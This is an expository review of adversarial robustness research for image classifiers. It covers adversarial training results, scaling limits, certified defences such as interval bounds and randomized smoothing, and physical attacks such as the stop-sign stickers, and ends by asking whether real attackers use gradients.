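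$$L\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big).$$

The left-hand term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The right-hand term penalises the network for changing its output when an attacker changes the image, and $1/\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. These are some of the results for a fairly small CIFAR-10 network under 20 steps of PGD:

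| Penalty $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

With a larger network and a penalty of 6, TRADES reached 84.9% accuracy on clean images and 56.6% under attack. Mądry's network reached 47.0% under the same attack. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which other contestants attacked each defended network without access to its gradients.

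#### Is the conflict inherent?

Accuracy and robustness must conflict if images of different classes are so similar that their allowed perturbations overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found no such overlap in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, nearly seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. In a dataset of house numbers, the smallest gap was 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

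Classes that are far enough apart allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust, so they concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods, which either let the network's output change too sharply around the images or generalise poorly. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy for TRADES and improved both clean and robust accuracy.

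However, the distances were measured only between photographs in a dataset. There could be a much closer image of another class that no one has photographed.

### Networks that train for too long

Rice and colleagues found that prolonged adversarial training can make a network less accurate on new images under attack, which they called robust overfitting. Engineers usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images tends to keep improving or at least hold steady. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network's accuracy under a ten-step attack peaked at 56.8% about halfway through training, shortly after the researchers reduced the size of the parameter updates. It then fell to 48.6% by the end, even as the network kept improving on attacked training images. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell from 37.3% to about 14.5%.

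Stopping training at the peak matched almost every improvement reported for newer methods since 2017. Plain PGD training, stopped early, had an error rate of 43.2% under attack, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES. TRADES itself depended on early stopping, and when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. They used the test images to choose when to stop, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but TRADES had the same advantage.

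Other standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalties on large weights and random alterations to the training images, did no better than early stopping. The exception was training on additional unlabelled images, which sometimes raised the peak. We would expect this from Schmidt's model, since a network with too few images to learn a robust rule can still memorise robust answers for those images.

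### From 46% to 75% on CIFAR-10

RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, so results from different years can be compared. The table lists strong results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The 2019 and 2020 figures come from *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website that reproduces part of the leaderboard. The 2021 figure comes from CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, the next three from Bartoldson and colleagues, and the last from *VanillaBench*.

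| Year | What was new | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 45.8% (20-step PGD) |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Small attacks on the network's weights during training | 60.04% |
| 2021 | Artificially generated training images | 66.1% |
| 2023 | Better generated images | 70.69% |
| 2023 | A modified network design | 71.07% |
| 2024 | A better balance of network size and data | 73.71% |
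| 2024 | A technique called MeanSparse | 75.28% |

The 2017 figure was not measured with AutoAttack, which would probably give a slightly lower one. Robust accuracy has risen by about 30 points since then, but progress seems to have slowed. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranked the 73.71% network first, and a month later *VanillaBench* ranked the MeanSparse network above it, but both networks date from 2024.

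More data and larger networks account for much of the rise. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists 50.1% robust accuracy for PreActResNet-18, a small network, when trained with the 2020 method and no extra images. The same design reached 58.5% in 2021 with 100 million generated images. A much larger network from the same 2021 work, WideResNet-70-16, reached 66.1%. The training methods also differed, so these gains of about 8 points each are only rough estimates of what data and size contribute. The modified design of 2023 added less than half a point.

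Generated images help even though the generator was itself trained on CIFAR-10 and adds no new photographs. One likely reason is that a network that is rarely or never trained on the same image twice cannot memorise robust answers to particular images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network entirely on generated images, and it reached 71.7%.

On ImageNet, the most robust networks now use newer designs such as ConvNeXt and Swin. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes two large networks of these kinds, trained for 300 passes through the data with strong random alterations to the images. Across the 30 ImageNet models in *VanillaBench*, robust accuracy averaged 46.7% when changes to each pixel were limited to 4/255, half the limit used for CIFAR-10.

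### Would more computing power solve the problem?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the results. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the next, but $E$ remains however much anyone spends. Worse images raise both $B$ and $E$.

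The formula implied that the previous record network was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. With high-quality images, the best policy was to increase network size and data at about the same rate. They followed this policy with more computation to train the 73.71% network, which took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

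According to the formula, however, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and getting close to that would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their record network used. They estimated that 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time would need about 3,000 years to perform them. This extrapolation across nine powers of ten is very uncertain and assumes today's training methods, but it makes it unlikely that simply training larger networks in the same way will close the gap.

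#### Images that also fool people

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacks change what the picture shows. To check this, three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 test images that the record network got wrong under AutoAttack. They did about 25% worse on the altered images than on the originals. If people correctly labeled all the images the network got right, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%.

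The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For about 280 of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the image look like another class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and estimated human accuracy to 96.5%.

The close match between the forecast limit and human accuracy may be partly a coincidence. The study tested only three people, and they knew what it was about. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so 90.5% doesn't measure how people would do against an attack designed to fool them. The altered pictures still weaken the argument from separated classes, because an image that people read as another animal can lie within 8/255 of a real photograph even if no real photograph of that animal does. They also suggest that 8/255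 is slightly too large a change to assume that the right label always stays the same.

### How much clean accuracy do robust models lose?

*VanillaBench* compared the clean accuracy of 186 models from RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the RobustBench models were on average, compared with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design and with the best ordinary model of any design.

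| Benchmark | Models | Average robust accuracy | Loss against similar design | Loss against best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The comparison with similar designs better estimates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models may also have better designs or far more training data. But about half of the matches use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. On CIFAR-100, using only exact matches reduces the average loss from 17.5 to 14.0 points. For ImageNet, the benchmark takes the accuracies of ordinary models from an older training recipe, so it may understate the loss there.

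On CIFAR-10, robust models now lose less accuracy on unaltered pictures than they used to. The MeanSparse network has 93.6% clean accuracy, compared with 87.3% for Mądry's, even though it is far more robust. But the best ordinary model has 99.5%, so MeanSparse makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures. The system with the smallest loss, 4.3 points relative to the best model, combines a robust network with an ordinary one.

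Researchers are still trying to reduce the loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training. *Generalist++* (2025) raised the clean accuracy of a robust ImageNet network from 64.0% to 65.5% and also slightly increased its robust accuracy. The 1.5-point gain in clean accuracy is small compared with the losses in the table.

### Does robustness extend to other changes?

A network trained against one kind of perturbation often gains some resistance to similar ones. Mądry's MNIST network, trained with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, remained fairly accurate against PGD with an L2 budget of 4.5. But its accuracy dropped sharply when the L-infinity budget rose only a little above 0.3. *Auto-ART* describes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that combines several kinds of attack. When each model faced the attack that hurt it most, accuracy was lower than random guessing.

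Training on huge collections of ordinary photographs helps classifiers withstand a different set of changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used six kinds of change, with no limit on how much they could alter the image, including coloured geometric patterns laid over the picture, blur and similar damage, and artistic versions of the same objects. On average, ten times as much data lowered the share of successful attacks by 3.2 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4 points.

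Under the fitted trend, increasing the training data from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would reduce the attacks' success rate only from about 36% to 23%. Larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so the two effects are hard to separate. Data quality seemed to matter more than quantity. The attacks succeeded least often, 10.3% of the time, against DINOv2, a family of models trained on a carefully selected collection of images. DINOv2 slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many images. None of the attacks used the models' gradients, so these results are not evidence that more data protects against small, calculated perturbations.

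Zimmerli and colleagues also trained a network on pictures covered with the geometric patterns. It learned to cope with new shapes but not new colours. Six human volunteers stayed above 93% accuracy even when the patterns were at their strongest.

A network can also be too resistant to small perturbations. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for small changes that alter what a person sees but leave the network's answer the same. They took an MNIST digit, shifted and rotated training digits from other classes to find the closest match, and then changed each pixel of the original by up to 0.3 towards that match. People read 21% of the resulting images as a different digit. Networks trained to ignore changes of this size agreed with the people on fewer than 5% of those images, and they made this kind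 of mistake more often than networks with no defence.

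## Can a classifier be proved robust?

A classifier that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to others. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested a small network that seemed robust on an image of a handwritten 8. They ran 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) from ten random starting points, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, and the network still classified the digit as an 8. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same budget that made the network classify it as a 2. After many defences had failed against better attacks, some researchers looked for proofs that would cover every perturbation within the budget, including those that no existing attack can find.

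Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a proof of robustness exists. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

### Checking every case

If we know which ReLU units are on (giving a positive output) and which are off (giving zero), the network is a linear function, and standard software can work out whether any allowed input changes the label. But there are too many combinations to check one by one. A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ of them, a number with 91 digits.

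*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to skip most of these combinations. The program starts by letting a unit's output disagree with its input, then repairs the disagreements one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same unit five times. Each split also narrows the possible values of the other units, and after splitting on about 10% of the units, the program could often settle the rest.

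They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype system that tells drones how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network had only five inputs and 300 ReLU units. For one input, proving that no adversarial example existed within 0.01 took 6 seconds, but proving it within 0.1 took four hours. For another, the program found an adversarial example within 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025. (The program used ordinary rounded arithmetic, so even these proofs were not completely watertight.)

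With a larger budget, more units could be either on or off, so there are more cases to check. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no exact method is likely to be fast in every case. By 2019 exact methods could handle networks of about 100,000 units, but only if the networks were trained in a way that limited what they could learn. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks.

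### Pushing an interval through a network

Interval bound propagation is much faster because it calculates only a lower and an upper bound for every unit, one layer at a time, rather than the exact answer. Suppose a layer computes $Wx + b$, and its inputs have midpoints $\mu$ and can move by up to $r$ in either direction. Its outputs then have midpoints $W\mu + b$ and can move by up to $|W|r$, where $|W|$ is $W$ with every entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU replaces any negative bound with zero.

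For example, take an input of $(0.6, 0.4)$ and a budget of 0.1, so that $x_1$ is between 0.5 and 0.7 and $x_2$ is between 0.3 and 0.5. A small network has two hidden units and gives the right answer if its score is positive:

- The first unit computes $h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2)$. The sum has a midpoint of 1.0 and can move by 0.2, so $h_1$ is between 0.8 and 1.2.
- The second computes $h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2 - 0.1)$. The part after the comma is between −0.1 and 0.3, so $h_2$ is between 0 and 0.3.
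- The score is $h_1 - 3h_2$. Its lowest possible value appears to be $0.8 - 3 \times 0.3 = -0.1$, and its highest 1.2.

The lower limit is negative, so the method cannot prove that the network is robust here. But the network is robust, since its score never falls below 0.1. The limit is too low because the method combined the lowest $h_1$, which requires $x_1 = 0.5$, with the highest $h_2$, which requires $x_1 = 0.7$.

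This error grows with depth. Suppose each layer outputs the sum and the difference of its two inputs, plus constants that keep every unit positive. After two layers the outputs are $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, plus constants. If each input can move by 0.1, each of these outputs can move by 0.2, but the interval method gives 0.4. The overestimate doubles with every further pair of layers, so after ten layers the intervals are 32 times too wide.

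#### A tighter bound

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, kept track of how the units depend on one another. If a ReLU's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, its output is never above the straight line

$$\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

In the example, $l = -0.1$ and $u = 0.3$, so $h_2$ is at most $0.75(x_1 - x_2)$. The score is therefore at least $-1.25x_1 + 3.25x_2$. This lower bound is smallest at $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, where it equals 0.1, which proves that the network is robust for this input. Researchers call the method a convex relaxation because it replaces the bent ReLU curve with a triangle that contains it.

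Wong and Kolter made this calculation fast enough to use during training. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, their network misclassified 1.80% of unaltered digits. PGD raised the error rate to 4.11%, and the proof showed that no attack could raise it above 5.82%. For an ordinary network, the error rate under PGD was 81.68% and the bound was 100%, which guarantees nothing. Their training method made the network both harder to fool and easier to prove robust, but it took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

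A network can even adapt to the cruder interval method. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on the worst scores that the intervals allowed, gradually raising the perturbation budget from zero. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the intervals alone certified 31.6% of test images, and a far slower exact solver raised this only to 32.0%. The best accuracy under attack at the same budget was already 45.8% in 2017 and reached 75.3% in 2024.

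The interval method did much worse on ImageNet. With pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and a budget of 1/255, Gowal and colleagues certified 6.1% of images, and clean accuracy fell from 51% to 16%. Work on this kind of training still uses small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a seven-layer network, to match other recent work.

### Randomized smoothing

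Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network at all. They built a new classifier around an existing one, the base classifier, and proved that the new one was robust. It works like this:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
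2. Get the base classifier's label for each copy.
3. Return the most common label.

Lecuyer and colleagues had already proposed the method and proved a guarantee for it, but Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that it can guarantee. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability that it gets the runner-up. No perturbation with an L2 length below

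$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the answer. As in the limit for the two spheres, $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of a bell curve into standard deviations above the mean. With two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$, and the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This shorter form is also safe with more classes, because the runner-up's probability can never exceed $1 - p_A$.

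With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 \approx 0.64$. If 99% of the copies get the same label, it rises to 1.16.

#### Why the guarantee holds

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the image. When an attacker changes the image, the cloud moves with it. Suppose the base classifier labels 90% of the original cloud "dog". We know nothing else about the classifier, so we have to assume the "dog" points are arranged in the way that helps the attacker most.

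The worst arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction of movement, with all the "dog" points on the near side and the other 10% on the far side. On a bell curve with $\sigma = 0.5$, that boundary is 0.64 from the original image. If the attacker moves the image 0.4 towards it, the boundary is 0.24 away, and about 68% of the copies are still called "dog". The share falls to half only when the image has moved 0.64. Any other arrangement leaves "dog" with at least as large a share. A classifier with this flat boundary could exist, so nobody can prove a radius larger than 0.64 from the probabilities alone.

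#### A guarantee with a confidence level

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to pick the most likely label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on $p_A$ with 99.9% confidence. If the classifier labels 90,000 of those copies "dog", the bound is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63. Each certificate therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

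Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the method can certify a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$. More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the best $\sigma$ for a radius of 0.5 was 0.25, which gave 67% clean accuracy. For a radius of 3, the best $\sigma$ was 1.0, which gave 44%.

### Removing the noise first

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues instead cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. They used both models without further training.

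Placing a denoiser before the classifier resembles the autoencoder defence from 2014, which failed once the attacker took the autoencoder into account. The smoothing proof holds even against such an attacker, because it makes no assumptions about the base classifier and so covers the denoiser and the classifier together.

The denoiser makes mistakes, though, and can give the classifier pictures unlike its training pictures. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) dealt with this by searching for noise that caused especially harmful denoising errors and training the classifier on the results. The table gives the certified accuracy of all three methods on ImageNet.

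| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 38.1% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 29% |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 images, so each has a margin of error of up to about 10 points. The gain over 2022 at a radius of 0.5 could be due to chance, but the gain at 3.0 is too large for that. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which also uses diffusion, had already reached 53.0% at a radius of 1.5.

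Later papers don't always report higher numbers. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) gives 32.7% at a radius of 1.5, which beats the methods it was compared with but is well below both diffusion results.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy under the L2 norm is now fairly close to accuracy under attack. At a radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 65.5% after some extra training of the classifier, compared with 43% for Cohen's method. The 20 RobustBench models tested at that radius average 76.4% under attack. The comparison is rough because the models differ and Carlini's classifier was also trained on a large collection of other photographs.

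### Guarantees without sampling

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks in which no layer can increase the distance between two points, so the layer bounds multiply to 1, compared with almost 800,000 for AlexNet in the 2013 calculation. They did this mainly with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect points without changing the distances between them. With two classes, the size of the network's score is a certified L2 radius. Computing this radius takes a single pass through the network, and the guarantee doesn't rely on statistics.

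The restriction lowers accuracy. With two billion parameters, their ImageNet network had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, far below the diffusion methods but well above the 14.2% of an earlier network of this type. On CIFAR-10, their best network had 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42.

### What the guarantees leave out

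A certificate covers only the changes it was calculated for. Wong and Kolter noted that simple rotations can fool a network, and that a limit on pixel changes does not cover them. The certified radii are also small. Cohen and colleagues point out that an L2 radius of 1 would let an attacker change 1,000 pixels by only 8 steps each, on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Smoothing is also slow. Cohen's method took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying one image took 1.5 seconds. They used 10,000 noisy copies per certificate, which would take about four hours at that rate. Classifying an image without certifying it requires far fewer copies. With 100, Cohen's classifier took 0.15 seconds, but it gave no answer for 12% of images, and an attacker could increase that share.

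Newer methods make certification faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) estimates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network and reports a nearly tenfold speedup. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method 9 to 12 times as fast as the leading diffusion methods, the only ones that certified more than it did on ImageNet.

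#### The barrier for L-infinity

The main obstacle to using smoothing for the L-infinity norm is that the required L2 radius grows with the number of input values, and more computing power would not change this. An attacker who may change each of $d$ values by up to $\epsilon$ can make a perturbation with an L2 length of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. To cover a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an L2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74. For 4/255 on ImageNet, it would need about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

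Cohen and colleagues hoped that other kinds of noise would work better for other norms. Three papers in 2020 showed that there was little room for improvement. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, 2020) proved that for a large family of noise distributions, the certifiable L-infinity radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the input dimension $d$ grows, which is no better than bell-curve noise achieves.

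Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that, for a guarantee to hold for every base classifier, the standard deviation of the noise must grow at least like $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ for 99% of the pixels. Pixel values have a fixed range, so in a large enough image the noise obscures the picture.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) found a similar limit for any method that uses only how often the base classifier is right under noise. A method that also used other information about the classifier might get past it.

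## How did one result become a research field, and did it address real threats?

Nearly all the work on attacks, defences and guarantees relies on the small-perturbation test. The test was easy to adopt, and the field grew quickly. By November 2019, a reading list by Carlini (2018) linked to a collection of more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. The collection had 13,697 entries when Carlini stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. It grew by about 180 papers a month between those dates.

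A group at Waseda University has continued the collection, using a program trained on Carlini's choices. The program found another 2,806 papers in the next eleven and a half months, or about 240 a month. But the subject has also broadened, so not all of this growth concerns the kind of attack that Szegedy and colleagues found. Many of the papers from August 2026 are about poisoned training data or tricking chatbots into breaking their rules.

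Security researchers took up the subject too. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) counted 88 papers on attacking or defending machine-learning models among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. The 2013 paper was runner-up for ICLR's Test of Time award in 2024, behind the paper that introduced the variational autoencoder, a type of generative model.

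### What made the subject easy to enter

Newcomers needed little equipment because MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small, free datasets and the one-step attack takes a single backpropagation per image. The result is a percentage that anyone can compare with earlier papers. CleverHans, a free software library, supplied ready-made attacks and small networks to test them on. By mid-2018, Gilmer and colleagues listed well over fifty papers that proposed defences under essentially the same rules. They took this as a sign of how much a measurable goal encourages follow-up work.

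Contests also drew people into the field. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) mentions one at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017 and another at the hacking event GeekPwn in 2018.

In a 2025 lecture, Biggio reported that widely used libraries had contained faulty versions of projected gradient descent (PGD) that could miss successful attacks. His group tested more than 100 attack implementations against one another because so many papers claimed to have the best new attack.

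Early work on AI safety also covered robustness. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda, listed five problems, including how to make systems behave well on inputs unlike their training data. In 2019 the US military research agency DARPA announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks gives companies and government agencies a common vocabulary.

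### Do the attacks survive a camera?

In most experiments, the attacker directly edits the numbers that the network receives. Someone trying to fool a security camera or a car can only change the scene in front of the camera, and tiny changes to pixels might be lost when the camera records the image.

Kurakin and colleagues tested this in 2016 by printing clean and altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer and photographing the pages with a phone. They used normal indoor lighting and pointed the camera roughly straight at the page. A program then cropped each picture from the photo and passed it to Inception v3. The table gives the network's accuracy on 102 randomly chosen pictures for each attack, with a budget of 16/255.

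| Attack | Altered pictures, original files | Altered pictures, photographed | Clean pictures, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

Printing and photographing the pictures barely weakened the crudest attack but removed most of the effect of the most precise one. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which the process is more likely to destroy. They had not adapted the pictures for the camera, so an attacker who did could expect better results. The printed pictures also fooled a phone app, even though the researchers had not used its network to make them.

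In *Accessorize to a crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) designed their attack to work through a camera. They printed patterned eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition by a face-recognition system or pass as someone else. They could change only the pixels on the frames, but by any amount. Most of their attacks assumed full knowledge of the system.

#### A turtle that looks like a rifle

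Other researchers soon reported that such attacks were hard to carry out under realistic changes of view, a dispute that *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, responded by including those changes in the search. Their method looks for an altered object $x'$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\log P\big(y^* \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\Big].$$

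Here $t$ is a random combination of angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, and $t(x')$ is the resulting picture of the object. The first term rewards a high probability for the attacker's chosen label $y^*$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises visible differences from the original object $x$. Averaging over many random views produces a pattern that works from most of them. Researchers later used the same averaging to defeat defences that resize images at random.

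They used this method to design the surface colours of a 3D-printed toy turtle and baseball, then took 100 photos of each from various viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photos and correctly in only 2%. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59% and correctly in 10%. It labelled unaltered copies of both objects correctly. Two objects are a small sample, but the attack also worked in simulation, where 200 altered objects received the chosen label from an average of 83% of viewpoints.

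#### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known physical attack is on road signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) chose signs partly because the eyeglass tests had kept pose, distance and lighting nearly constant. They first calculated a perturbation covering the whole sign to find where the network was most sensitive, then confined the changes to a few black and white stickers there. Like the turtle, the stickers had to work under many viewing conditions, but this time the researchers represented those conditions with real photos of signs as well as simulated changes.

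The researchers trained two networks themselves, one to recognise 17 kinds of American sign and the other to recognise German signs, though they replaced the German stop signs with American ones. They tried to make each network classify a stop sign as a particular speed limit sign. The table shows how often this worked with the best stickers.

| Test | American signs | German signs |
|---|---|---|
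| Still photos from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away | 100% | 80% |
| Video from a car driving at up to 20 miles per hour | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| Partly random cropping | 70% | 60% |

In the first two tests, the researchers cropped each picture by hand so that the sign was in the position the attack was designed for. Some attacks also succeeded only by small margins. At one position, the American network gave the speed limit a probability of 37% and the stop sign 31%. Stickers shaped like the words "LOVE" and "HATE" worked in only two-thirds of the still photos.

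A self-driving car has to find a sign in a wider scene before it can read it. Three months after the first version of the stop-sign paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that programs built to do this still recognised the altered signs. The stop-sign researchers, who had supplied data for the test, later adapted their method to attack one such program, YOLO. Neither group tested a complete self-driving system, which could also combine many frames and other information before acting.

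### Would an attacker bother?

Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether anyone would want to carry out such an attack. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real situation in which an attacker would need to make a change that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but the viewers want the stream to work, so they will put up with obvious cropping or a recording of a television screen. An intruder who has to get past both a face-recognition camera and a guard would do better with a good disguise than with glasses patterned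 to fool the camera. A driver avoiding speed cameras can spray the number plate with a coating that is supposed to spoil photographs, whether software or a person checks them.

An attacker may be able to succeed just by submitting ordinary, unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Defences that lower accuracy on unaltered pictures make it easier. On CIFAR-10, an attacker would need to try about 16 random pictures on average to find one that the defended MeanSparse network gets wrong, compared with about 200 for the best ordinary model.

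They also used different rules to attack the robust MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained. They could change a digit's blank background as much as they liked, but not the strokes or nearby pixels. People could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused an error, typically after about six tries.

#### The value of a toy problem

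Goodfellow co-wrote that paper but disagreed with part of it. In a separate passage, he argued that security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them on other models. The one-step attack selects a single point near each image, a tiny part of the space, yet it reliably causes an error in an undefended model.

On this view, the best model depends on how often it will be attacked. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 99.5% of unaltered pictures and no attacked ones, while the MeanSparse network correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones. If all errors are equally bad, the MeanSparse network is the better choice only when more than about 7% of the pictures have been attacked. Few systems are likely to face attacks that often, but errors caused by an attacker may matter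 far more than other errors in a security system.

Goodfellow agreed that the small-perturbation game was "not a current, applied security problem", and compared it to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the game in 2014 hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems, but the robustness of the best defences had not carried over.

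This is a strong objection to using the game to choose a defence for a real product, but a weaker one to using it for science. To test whether networks learn patterns that people cannot see, researchers had to measure and control the changes exactly, and the game let them do this. Their findings about networks do not depend on whether criminals ever use such attacks.

### Do real attackers use gradients?

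Apruzzese and colleagues had the idea for their paper after a 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". To check this, the researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

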